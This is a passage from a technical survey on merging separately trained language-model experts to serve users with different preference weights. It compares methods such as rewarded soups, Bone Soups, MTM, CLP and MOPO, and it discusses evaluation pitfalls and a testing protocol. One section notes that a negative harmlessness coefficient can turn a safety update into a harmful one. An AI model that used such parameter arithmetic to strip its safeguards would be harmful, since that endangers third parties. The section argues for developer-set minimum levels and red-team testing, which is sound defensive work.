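| Best average, λ ≈ (0, 0.30, 0.70) | 26.8% | 29.4% | 43.8% | 88% |
| Best model | 23.0% | 32.1% | 44.8% | 100% |

Extrapolation removes the loss altogether. If the reference model's weights are all zero, adding the task vectors with coefficients of (0, 0.58, 0.82) gives exactly the best model. The theorem only rules out reaching that model with coefficients that sum to one.

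Agnihotri and colleagues present the theorem as proof that merging is not Pareto-optimal, but their counterexample shows only that the averages miss part of the Pareto front. Every average in it is the best model for some user. For instance, the one with $\lambda = (0, 1/3, 2/3)$ is optimal for preference weights of about (0.15, 0.26, 0.59), so no other model dominates it. Merging can also produce dominated models, as the earlier example with two quadratic rewards showed. Agnihotri and colleagues also apply the result to MODPO and Rewards-in-Context, although neither method averages weights.

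### How much an existence proof tells us

A single counterexample shows that merging perfect experts doesn't always produce a perfect model, but we can't tell from it how often real experts merge badly or how much is lost when they do.

The counterexample also depends on how the experts store what they have learned. Suppose all three send the input through the same hidden unit and differ only in their output weights. Each expert gives the same probabilities as before, but the averaged model's logits are $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda^2$, so setting $\lambda = \mu$ gives every user the best model. Separate training does not favour weights that merge well.

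Shi and colleagues make a similar point about real architectures. If the experts differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their logits, which is what MOD does. If they differ in a self-attention layer, averaging their weights can fail badly. Attention scores depend on the product of $Q$ and $K$, so flipping the sign of both matrices leaves an expert's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the flipped expert with the original makes both matrices zero. Such a flip is unlikely when the experts are fine-tuned from a shared start, but the theorem does not require one.

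For penalties other than KL, averaging can fail even in a network that stores one logit per answer. Averaging logits gives a geometric mixture of the experts' probabilities, which is the right mixture only under KL. The error can be tiny, but it is still a failure under the theorem. For example, with the forward KL penalty, $f(x) = -\log x$, and three possible answers, two experts might each give a different answer a probability of 50% and the remaining answers 25% each. For a user who weights the objectives equally, the best model gives each expert's top answer 36.6%, while the averaged model gives each 36.9%.

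The most serious case involves penalties that let an answer's probability fall to exactly zero, such as total variation and chi-squared. Shi and colleagues give an example with no penalty at all. Answer A scores (1, −1) on two objectives and B scores (−1, 1). Of two other answers, C and D, one scores (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0, 0). The expert for the first objective always gives A, and the expert for the second always gives B. A user who weights the objectives equally would want whichever of C and D scores 0.5 on both. But the experts are the same in either case, so no method that relies only on them can identify the right answer, whether it averages weights or mixes probabilities.

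A KL penalty avoids this because every answer keeps some probability, and the expert's odds between C and D indicate which is better. But if the penalty is very weak, those probabilities become so small that a real model may not learn them accurately. Experts that stay closer to the reference model should therefore work better when merged into a compromise.

### When experts forget each other's skills

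*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent merging failures. Its expert models learned capabilities, not preferences, through supervised fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference alignment.

In one experiment, a maths expert and a code expert were trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, each on a single kind of data, and merged in different proportions. As the code expert's share grew, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%. Code accuracy rose, but no merged model matched both experts. When each expert trained on 70% of its own data and 30% of the other's, the merged model did well on both subjects over a wide range of proportions.

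Much of the fall in maths accuracy seems to come from the code expert rather than from averaging. On its own, the code expert scored only 54% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 11 points across repeated evaluations, while the maths expert scored 84%. The code expert has lost maths ability, so giving it more weight makes the merged model worse at maths. When Kim and colleagues added a third expert, for following instructions, and tuned the coefficients, the ordinary merge scored 83.1% on MATH-500, almost as high as the maths expert.

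The other experiment merged an expert that thinks at length before answering with one that answers directly. The merged model was supposed to do either on request, but the two modes collapsed into one, and the length of its answers depended on which expert had the larger coefficient, not on the mode specified in the prompt. On Qwen3-4B-Base, answers also became extremely long at one merge ratio. Experts trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two modes kept them separate on both this model and OLMo-7B.

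This collapse would matter less for preference weights, because a user who moves a slider from thorough to brief wants the coefficients to control the length of every answer. It would still matter if the model also had to respond to instructions in the prompt, such as a request for one short answer from a user who normally prefers long ones. The lower overlap that Sasaki and Sato found between DPO updates on GPT-2 is another reason to expect milder interference between preference experts.

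Some methods edit the task vectors after training to reduce interference. TIES discards the smallest entries of each task vector, picks one sign for each weight and averages only the entries with that sign. If three experts change a weight by +3, +1 and −2, the total is positive, so TIES averages +3 and +1 to get 2, whereas a plain average of all three would give 0.67. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Neither method can restore a skill that an expert has lost. In Kim and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B-Base, TIES scored an average of 69.0% on five maths, code and instruction-following benchmarks, and DARE followed by TIES scored 66.8%.

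### Bone Soups: experts trained on mixed rewards

In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train each expert, which they call a backbone model, on a mixture of all the rewards, with most of the weight on one of them. For two objectives, the first expert might train with preference weights of (0.8, 0.2) and the second with (0.2, 0.8).

The coefficients can no longer equal the user's preference weights, because a coefficient of 1 on the first expert now corresponds to a preference of (0.8, 0.2). Put the experts' training weights into the columns of a matrix $B$, and the coefficients follow from

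$$B\lambda = \mu, \qquad \lambda = B^{-1}\mu.$$

For a user at (0.6, 0.4), the first row gives $0.8\lambda_1 + 0.2\lambda_2 = 0.6$. Since the coefficients sum to one, $\lambda_1 = 2/3$ and $\lambda_2 = 1/3$. With $n$ objectives, every expert puts a weight of $b_{\text{main}}$ on its main reward and $b_{\text{other}} = (1-b_{\text{main}})/(n-1)$ on each of the others, which gives

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mu_i - b_{\text{other}}}{b_{\text{main}} - b_{\text{other}}}.$$

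A user who gives an objective less weight than it had in any expert's training gets a negative merging coefficient. In the example, $\mu = (1, 0)$ gives $\lambda = (4/3, -1/3)$, so serving users with extreme preferences requires extrapolation.

Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with two rewards that depend on two model weights, $x$ and $y$:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

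The single-reward experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their even average is (2, 0). The best model for equal preference weights is at (2, −0.6). Experts trained on 60/40 mixtures are at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average, (2, −0.58), is very close to the best model.

Their example covers only the middle of the front. The table extends it to other users and shows how far the weighted reward falls below the best possible (zero means no loss). The last column averages over users whose weights are spread evenly from one extreme to the other.

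| Experts' training weights | μ = (0.5, 0.5) | μ = (1, 0) | μ = (0, 1) | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in rewarded soups | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Mixing the rewards helps most users but hurts those at the extremes, especially when the rewards are mixed too much. Some of the advantage of mixed-reward experts also comes from the choice of coefficients. The table uses $\lambda = \mu$ for rewarded soups, but when the preference weights are equal, a coefficient of about 0.71 on the second single-reward expert is best and reduces the loss from 0.90 to 0.26. A fair test of mixed-reward experts should therefore tune the coefficients for rewarded soups too.

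Xie and colleagues choose $b_{\text{main}}$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training experts at each setting for 20% of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes. These short runs increase the compute needed to train the experts by up to 60%. After merging, the method extrapolates away from the starting model, as Zheng and colleagues' method does. The extrapolation factor is between 0.1 and 0.5 and is tuned on validation data.

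Bone Soups tests its method on LLaMA-2-7B, as an assistant and a summariser of Reddit posts, and on the smaller T5-large, for long-form question answering. The table shows hypervolumes. Higher is better, and values are comparable only within a row.

| Objectives | Model | Rewarded soups | MOD | Bone Soups | Gain over rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | LLaMA-2-7B | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 17% |
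| Helpful, humorous | LLaMA-2-7B | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 11% |
| Faithful, preferred summaries | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 84% |
| Factual, relevant answers | T5-large | 0.28 | – | 0.35 | 25% |
| Complete, relevant answers | T5-large | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 5% |
| Factual, complete answers | T5-large | 0.17 | – | 0.20 | 18% |

MOD did about as well as rewarded soups, which suggests that averaging the weights did little damage in these tasks. The single-reward experts limited performance, and combining them differently barely helped. This result supports mixed-reward training more directly than the theorem does, since the theorem concerns the averaging step.

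The final extrapolation makes the size of the gain uncertain, because extrapolating a trained model can raise its scores without any change to the experts. If the rewarded soups were not also extrapolated, part of the difference comes from that step. Comparing both methods with and without extrapolation would show how much. The 84% gain on summaries most needs this comparison because it is much larger than the others.

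One result does show that solving for the coefficients helps. When Xie and colleagues merged the same backbone models with $\lambda = \mu$, the front was worse than that of rewarded soups for the pair of factuality and completeness, and only slightly better for the other two pairs. This makes sense because an expert trained at (0.8, 0.2) already includes some of the second objective, so using $\mu$ directly counts that objective twice, and a user at (0.8, 0.2) would get a model aimed at about (0.68, 0.32).

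Most of the evaluation used reward models. GPT-4 also ranked Bone Soups above rewarded soups on factuality and relevance, but Xie and colleagues ran no human evaluation.

MAGE (merge and guide), a 2025 successor from the same research group, adds a decoding step. It first merges backbone models to suit the user, then merges models that estimate the value of partial answers, and uses the merged value model to steer the merged backbone's choice of tokens. This gives finer control than averaging alone but requires running a second model during generation.

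### Merging in rounds

Mixed-reward experts can still drift apart if they train for a long time. One answer is to merge them during training and restart all of them from the merged model, as Ghari and colleagues did for a single fixed weighting. Mixture-Trained Merging (MTM), Kim and colleagues' method, also uses each merge to decide what the experts should train on next:

1. Train one expert per objective from the current shared model. In the first round, each expert sees only its own data.
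2. Merge the experts with many different sets of coefficients and score every merged model on every objective. An optimisation algorithm proposes coefficients that are likely to extend the Pareto front, so there is no need to test a full grid.
3. Make the merged model with the highest average score the new shared model.
4. For each expert, find the merged model that scores highest on that expert's objective without letting the others fall below a threshold. Use its coefficients to set the expert's next data mixture.
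5. Repeat from the first step, with shorter training in each round.

Suppose that after the first round the best merge for maths has coefficients of 0.7 on the maths expert, 0.2 on the code expert and 0.1 on the instruction-following expert. In the second round, the maths expert trains on 70% maths, 20% code and 10% instruction-following data. Using coefficients as data proportions relies on the approximation that, for small updates, averaging separately trained models is about the same as training one model on mixed data.

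Because each new data mixture is a weighted average of the previous ones, the experts' training data can only become more alike. For example, if two experts have mixtures of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), averaging them with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the first expert a new mixture of (0.66, 0.34). Averaging keeps the experts close together, but MTM can't make an expert more specialised again if a previous round mixed in too much other data.

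Kim and colleagues compared MTM with several merging methods on Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, using 10,000 training examples per expert. MTM had the highest average score on both models, with the largest improvements in instruction following. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B-Base, however, it scored 82.4%, slightly below the tuned ordinary merge at 83.1%. The two tied at 64.6% on a code benchmark with OLMo-7B.

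MTM used 70–75% of the training budget of the single-objective experts because it cut later rounds short. A version with one round and no reuse of the first experts used twice the budget of ordinary expert training and generally did worse. These figures cover only training. Scoring dozens of merged models in each round could also take a lot of compute if the evaluations require long answers.

The data mixtures and coefficients found on Qwen3-4B-Base also worked fairly well on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average score over three benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 34.1% for an equal merge and 33.4% for training on an equal mixture. However, maths accuracy was 32%, compared with 37% for the equal merge.

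Mixing preference data would have an additional effect with DPO. When two objectives rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, training an expert only on the first objective keeps increasing the lead of the answer it ranks higher, because the loss has no finite minimum. If the data is mixed so that 70% of the labels favour that answer and 30% favour the other, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so training no longer pushes the lead up indefinitely. This should help keep experts close enough to merge, but Kim and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

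MTM is designed to produce one model that is good at everything, whereas preference alignment needs a model for each user. Developers could keep the experts from the last round and merge them with coefficients chosen for each user. A wide range of coefficients worked in Kim and colleagues' tests, which suggests this is feasible as long as the experts still differ enough to give users a real choice.

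### Training on the merge itself

Both remedies make good merges more likely without training the merged models that users will get. Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains them directly. Each training step draws random preference weights and builds the merged model

$$\theta(\mu) = \theta_0 + \sum_i\mu_i\tau_i.$$

The merged model answers prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts all the task vectors together to increase its $\mu$-weighted reward. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the merged weights, task vector $\tau_i$ receives the gradient $\mu_i g$. Rewarded soups trains each task vector only with all the weight on its own objective. CLP also trains with the weight split between objectives, so if an update works alone but interferes with the other task vectors, it lowers the reward and training corrects it.

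In the three-answer counterexample, the merged model is optimal for every $\mu$ if all three updates use the same hidden unit. Separate training doesn't favor this solution, but CLP does, because any other arrangement gives some users a lower reward.

When the best weights follow a curve, a straight line can only approximate them. In Xie and colleagues' two-reward example, the best value of $y$ follows the curve $(1-5\mu_2)/(1+3\mu_2)$. The best line has an average loss over all users of about 0.05, compared with 0.51 for rewarded soups. Bone Soups with training weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) happens to produce almost the same line. So in this example, training two experts on well-chosen mixtures gives nearly all the benefit of training the merged models directly. With a real model, developers don't know the right mixtures beforehand, whereas CLP finds the line by training.

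On two summarisation datasets, CLP's Pareto front dominated those of existing methods, including rewarded soups. To save memory, CLP can make only some of the weights, such as those in the attention layers, depend on the preferences.

Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues (2024), makes the preference-dependent part smaller still. It adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix:

$$W(\mu) = W_0 + \sum_j\sigma_j\,p_jq_j^\top + s\sum_i\mu_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

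The first sum is the same for every user and holds what the objectives have in common. The second has one component per objective, and the preference weights and a learned scale $s$ set the components' strengths. Training draws a new $\mu$ at each step and can use either RLHF or DPO. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each objective's component has only 8,192 numbers.

Because the components are small, a server with many users can also keep $W_0$ fixed and apply different strengths to different requests in the same batch, instead of switching models as it would with rewarded soups. But all the components train together, so adding an objective means retraining.

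HyperDPO (Ren et al., 2024) applies the same sampling of preferences to DPO and extends it to ranked lists of more than two answers. For language models, it turns the preference weights into learned vectors that accompany the prompt, and keeps the network's weights the same for every user. It is therefore closer to prompt conditioning than to merging, although the vectors can represent any weighting continuously, without depending on how the model responds to a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless".

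## Setting the coefficients and testing the combined model

Once the experts are trained, someone has to choose the coefficients λ and check that the merged model behaves as intended. Setting λ = μ needs no testing, but it often gives a different balance from the one the user asked for.

### Why λ = μ can miss

Different reward scales are the simplest reason why λ = μ may not maximize the weighted sum of rewards. Suppose helpfulness ranges from 40 to 70 between the two experts, and harmlessness from −1 to 2. With equal preference weights, a gain of 3 points in helpfulness, a tenth of its range, offsets the loss of the whole harmlessness range. The model with the highest weighted sum will therefore be close to the helpfulness expert, while λ = μ gives the midpoint whatever the units.

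Developers can rescale each objective so that the worse expert scores 0 and the better expert scores 1. They should then keep the scaling constants fixed, because otherwise retraining an expert would change what a weight of 0.5 means.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the scale problem in *Meta-Aligner*, where they trained a small network to choose preference weights for each prompt. Computing the weights directly from reward scores instead gave worse results than using random weights. For one pair of summary objectives, changing the constant that scales the scores before this computation changed the shape of the whole front.

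The right coefficients also depend on the size of each update. An expert trained for longer or at a higher learning rate usually has a longer task vector, so the same coefficient moves the model further. Dividing each task vector by its length only partly corrects this, since two updates of equal length can change behaviour by different amounts. Curvature adds a further error, as in the earlier example where equal preference weights required a coefficient of 0.8.

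### Calibrating on validation prompts

The remedy is to measure what each coefficient does. The developer builds several merged models, runs them on the same validation prompts and records every objective's score. Suppose five averages of a helpfulness expert and a brevity expert give these rescaled scores, with weighted sums for three users on the right:

| λ on the brevity expert | Helpfulness | Brevity | μ = (0.7, 0.3) | μ = (0.5, 0.5) | μ = (0.3, 0.7) |
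|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.715 | 0.545 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The user with equal weights should get a coefficient of 0.75 rather than 0.5. The helpfulness and brevity columns don't depend on μ, so the developer can measure them once and use them to calculate the coefficient for every later user. The developer needs to run new tests only when a user cares about a quality that hasn't been measured.

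A user might also expect a slider set halfway to give answers halfway in brevity between those of the two experts. Interpolating between the rows gives a coefficient of about 0.59 for that, while 0.75 maximises the weighted sum. The developer has to decide which coefficient the halfway setting uses and tell users what it means.

Small differences in such a table may be noise. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.013, so the first user's preference for 0.25 over 0.5 is barely detectable. Comparing two models prompt by prompt makes small differences easier to detect, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores.

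Picking the best of many models also inflates the winner's score. If 66 models were equally good and their measurement errors independent, the apparent winner would score about 2.4 standard errors too high on average. The developer should therefore score the chosen model again on prompts that were not used to choose it.

### What the search costs

For $n$ experts whose coefficients sum to one, a grid in steps of 0.1 contains $\binom{n+9}{n-1}$ models. With task arithmetic, if each coefficient varies independently from 0 to 1, the same step size gives $11^n$ models.

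| Objectives | Weighted averages | Free coefficients from 0 to 1 | Answers needed for the averages, at 500 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 121 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 66 | 1,331 | 33,000 |
| 4 | 286 | 14,641 | 143,000 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 161,051 | 500,500 |

At 0.05 seconds per token, generating 500-token answers one at a time would take 38 hours for two objectives and almost 3,500 hours for five. Generating answers in parallel shortens both times a lot, but the ratio between them stays the same.

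Bayesian search tests fewer models by learning from each result. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score at untested coefficients and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It then tests the coefficients with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. For a prediction with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a best score of $b$, this is

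$$(m-b)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = (m-b)/s,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score is 6.0. A setting predicted at 6.1 ± 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11, while one predicted at 5.8 ± 0.6 has 0.15. The search tests the second, because its score could turn out to be much higher.

To serve many users, the developer should fit a separate prediction for each objective and choose tests that are likely to enlarge the front. The fitted predictions then give an estimate for any μ. The method assumes that scores change smoothly with the coefficients, so it could miss a sudden collapse into incoherent text between two tested settings.

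### Comparing two fronts fairly

A fair comparison holds the starting model, algorithm and settings constant, as Rame and colleagues did. The training budget should also be equal and include any short runs and validation tests used to choose settings.

Comparisons should also use the same number of weightings for each method, because adding points to a front can increase its hypervolume. When Xie and colleagues compared methods on completeness and relevance, rewarded soups had a hypervolume of 0.82 with eleven points on its front, and multi-objective RLHF had 0.61 with three. Yet they still treat multi-objective RLHF as the standard that merging should approach.

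*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst score on each objective in any of its experiments as the shared reference point for hypervolume. This treats all methods alike, but including one very bad baseline moves the point and can change the relative gaps between the other methods. Reporting results for two reference points shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of point.

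Repeated runs are needed to check whether one method beat another by chance. Xie and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and Bone Soups outperformed rewarded soups each time. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Their short trial runs favoured a main training weight of 0.6 for all three pairs of question-answering objectives, but full training gave slightly higher hypervolumes at 0.7 for one pair (0.89 against 0.86) and at 0.8 for another (0.21 against 0.20).

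Tan and colleagues propose PLC, a reinforcement-learning method that lets one objective worsen temporarily when the others gain enough. A constant called the temperature controls how readily the method allows this. The sum of the humour and helpfulness scores was about 2.5 at a temperature of 0.05, 1.7 at 0.5, 2.4 at 1 and 1.8 at 5. They conclude that low temperatures work best, but the scores don't change steadily with temperature, so the differences could also be variation between training runs. Running each setting several times would show whether they are, and would also catch errors like the contradictory results for repeated settings in TS-DPO.

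### Measures beyond hypervolume

Tan and colleagues add three measures. Let $Y$ be the set of $N$ average reward vectors that a method reached, and $K$ the number of objectives. Maximum spread measures how much of the range the method covers:

$$\text{MS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\max_{y\in Y} y_k - \min_{y\in Y} y_k\Big)^2}.$$

Spread does not measure the quality of the models. The models A (8, 2), B (6, 5) and C (3, 8) from the first section have a spread of 5.5, and removing B leaves it unchanged. Adding a broken model that scores (0, 0) raises the spread to 8.

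Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each point $v$ of a reference front $P^*$ to the nearest model, so lower is better:

$$\text{IGD} = \frac{1}{|P^*|}\sum_{v\in P^*}\min_{y\in Y}\lVert v-y\rVert.$$

Because the true front is unknown, Tan and colleagues build $P^*$ from the best points of all the methods they tested. A method that supplies most of those points automatically gets a low distance, and adding another method to the comparison can change the results of all the others. A method with evenly spread but worse models can also get a better IGD than one with better models that leave a gap. If A, B and C form the reference front, a method with only A and C has an IGD of 1.20. A method that falls 0.5 short of all three points on both objectives has a lower IGD of 0.71, although A and C dominate two of its three models.

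Preference compliance is the average cosine between the requested weights and the resulting rewards:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mu_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert\mu_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th weighting tested and $y_i$ is the reward vector it produced. The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the reward vector, so (0.1, 0.1) scores the same as (10, 10). Adding a constant to a reward changes the cosine, even though it doesn't change which answer is better.

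High PLC values are also easy to reach. Tan and colleagues tested weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on the first objective. A model that scored (1, 1) regardless of the requested weighting would have a PLC of 0.90 on these weightings. Their statement that PLC stays above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of control.

A more direct test is to take every pair of weightings and count how often the one with more weight on an objective also has the higher score on it. Xu and colleagues found that with RiC, which puts target scores in the prompt, raising an objective's weight sometimes lowered its score. In tests by Xie and colleagues on summaries, RiC had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soups (1.23 against 1.12). But only 6 of RiC's points were on the front, against 11 for Bone Soups, and RiC scored lower for controllability (0.82 against 1.00), so Bone Soups is the better choice for someone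 building a slider.

### What the scores can miss

All these measures depend on the grader, and RiC's collapse under new reward models showed the risk of scoring with the one used in training. Tan and colleagues scored their models both with reward models and with DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model that rated 500 answers from 0 to 10. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B with equal preference weights:

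| Model | Reward models: helpful / harmless | DeepSeek-V3.2: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 1.91 / −1.23 | 5.79 / 8.47 |
| Harmlessness expert | −0.35 / 1.12 | 3.57 / 8.71 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.68 / −0.09 | 4.03 / 8.33 |
| RiC | 1.42 / −0.10 | 4.41 / 8.56 |
| GAPO | 1.72 / −0.33 | 5.18 / 8.87 |
| PLC | 1.93 / 0.18 | 5.71 / 9.28 |

The table corrects two apparent errors in the published results. The labels of the two experts seem to be swapped, and the helpfulness score for rewarded soups is printed as −0.68, which doesn't fit its published average of 0.29.

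The graders give different estimates of how much the objectives conflict. The reward model scores the helpfulness expert 2.35 points lower on harmlessness than the harmlessness expert, which is more than the standard deviation between answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores it only 0.24 points lower on a ten-point scale. The choice of grader therefore affects how much a harmlessness coefficient seems to matter.

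PLC has the highest average rating from both graders, which makes its lead more credible. Its average rating from DeepSeek-V3.2 is 7.49 ± 2.53, against 7.03 ± 2.75 for GAPO, where ± describes variation between individual ratings. The averages have standard errors below 0.1, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the lead, though a second training run could still change it.

Rewarded soups did poorly here. The soup was rated below the midpoint between the two experts on both helpfulness, where the midpoint was 4.68, and harmlessness, where it was 8.59. The soup also scored slightly below the midpoint on the reward models, and the result held for a 1-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3.2. This contradicts the first hypothesis of Rame and colleagues, which their own tests on an older model had supported. The result needs replication because it comes from one team's version of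 a competing method, but a developer shouldn't assume that averaging two experts' weights gives a model at least as good as the line between their scores.

Language-model judges are biased, especially towards long answers, and this bias inflated Zheng and colleagues' largest gain from extrapolation. The bias matters most when brevity is an objective, because the judge then penalises what the user requested. Testers should report average length with every score and compare answers of similar length.

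Cutting answers short creates the opposite problem, because a model that has learned to write thorough answers may be stopped before it finishes them. Tan and colleagues stopped generation at 128 tokens, and Xu and colleagues stopped it at 128 for the assistant task and 48 for summaries.

Human evaluation is rare in this field, although it reversed a ranking when people compared Personalized Soups with a single trained model. Xu and colleagues measured quality only with reward models.

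Merging can also harm qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure. Xu and colleagues show how their model responded when asked whether touring musicians are never faithful. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it replied that it lacked evidence. With all the weight on helpfulness, it agreed that musicians are more prone to affairs and cited an unnamed study. Neither objective measures honesty, so the scores wouldn't show this loss. The main scores also didn't reflect the excessive refusals and worse second replies that extrapolation caused.

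### Setting minimum levels instead of weights

People rarely know what weights they want. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even mean. Their method, multi-objective preference optimization (MOPO), maximises one primary objective and sets a minimum level for each of the others:

$$\max_\pi\; p(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_k(\pi)\ge b_k \text{ for every secondary objective } k.$$

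Here $p(\pi)$ is the probability that the model's answer beats a comparison answer on the primary objective, $q_k(\pi)$ is the same probability for objective $k$, and $b_k$ is the minimum. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\big(p(y)+\textstyle\sum_k\gamma_k q_k(y)\big)/\beta\Big),$$

where $p(y)$ and $q_k(y)$ are the probabilities for a single answer $y$. Each multiplier $\gamma_k$ rises while objective $k$ is below its minimum, and falls to zero if the objective clears it easily. The formula is the optimum for a weighted sum, so the minimum levels determine the weights. With one secondary objective and $\gamma = 0.5$, the result corresponds to preference weights of (0.67, 0.33).

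A finite dataset can make a model appear to meet a minimum when it doesn't. MOPO therefore requires a pessimistic estimate to meet the minimum. This estimate is the lowest value that results from reweighting the data within a set limit.

The practical version gives weaker guarantees than the formula suggests. Agnihotri and colleagues don't know in advance which minimums are achievable, so they regularly reset each one to a fixed fraction of the level an earlier version of the model reached. If that fraction were 0.9 and the model only just met the minimum each time, ten resets would lower the minimum by 65%. A developer who needs a guaranteed level of harmlessness should keep that minimum fixed.

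Agnihotri and colleagues report averages over five runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, MOPO scored 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.46 for harmlessness, while RiC scored 0.41 and 0.47, and MODPO scored 0.32 and 0.33. PARM, which steers a frozen model with a reward model that takes the user's preferences as input, scored 0.40 and 0.42. On Mistral-7B, PARM and MOPO were equally harmless, and PARM's slight lead in helpfulness (0.48 against 0.45) was within the variation between runs. With three objectives on Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored highest for helpfulness and humour but was less harmless than PARM (0.17 against 0.23).

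They also used MOPO to keep answers within a range of lengths, and the average length stayed within the range in every test. A limit on the average still allows individual answers to fall outside the range. That may be acceptable for length, but a model with good average harmlessness can still give a few very dangerous answers.

MOPO trains a new model for each set of minimum levels, but a developer with merged models can apply such minimums when choosing coefficients. In the calibration table, the most helpful model with a brevity of at least 0.3 has a coefficient of 0.5. Its brevity is 0.35, only slightly above the minimum. If the standard error were 0.03 and the developer wanted a margin of two standard errors, the model would need a brevity of at least 0.36 and would fail. The next model that passes has a coefficient of 0.75.

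### Who should control harmlessness

Rame and colleagues give the main argument for letting people choose trade-offs after training. If engineers fix the balance beforehand, they make a value judgement on everyone's behalf, and users can't see what they gave up. A consensus setting can also represent marginalised groups poorly. Choosing afterwards, with the options visible, makes the decision more transparent. Overcautious models can also cause harm, for example when a nurse can't get a clear answer about an overdose.

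The argument for fixed bounds is that a user's choice of coefficients may harm other people. A preference for curt answers mainly affects the user, but lowering the harmlessness coefficient to get help with arson endangers others. Some of the people with the strongest reason to lower it are the ones it is meant to stop. Parameter arithmetic makes such misuse easy because a negative coefficient turns a safety update into a harmful one without further training.

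We think the limits should be based on the second argument, and how much choice people have within them should be based on the first. Users can freely control style, length and humour. A business with a legitimate need, such as a poison-control service, could get a wider range for harmlessness after checks, but no customer should be able to go below a minimum the developer has tested.

That minimum has to apply to the model's measured behaviour as well as to the coefficient, because adding another preference vector can lower harmlessness, as Liang and colleagues' support vector did. Extrapolating helpfulness could have a similar effect. Bounds also work only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who can download the experts can combine them with any coefficients.

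### A short test protocol

1. Before training, fix the data, compute budget, scaling constants and reference points, and set aside separate prompts for validation and final testing.
2. Score the starting model, each expert and a range of merged models on the validation prompts. Use these scores to map preference weights or minimum levels to coefficients.
3. Test the chosen models on the final prompts, and repeat the whole process with at least three training seeds.
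4. Compare them with λ = μ, with a single model that takes the preference in its prompt, and with a model trained directly on the weighted sum, using the same number of weightings for each.
5. Publish every score along with the hypervolume, and count how often a higher weight on an objective raises its score.
6. Use a grader that played no part in training, control for answer length, and have people compare a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.
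7. Test general knowledge, reasoning, long conversations and refusals of harmless questions, and compare the results with the starting model.
8. Send harmful requests to the models at the extremes of every coefficient that users can move. Even if none of 500 requests succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, so a public service needs a much larger test.
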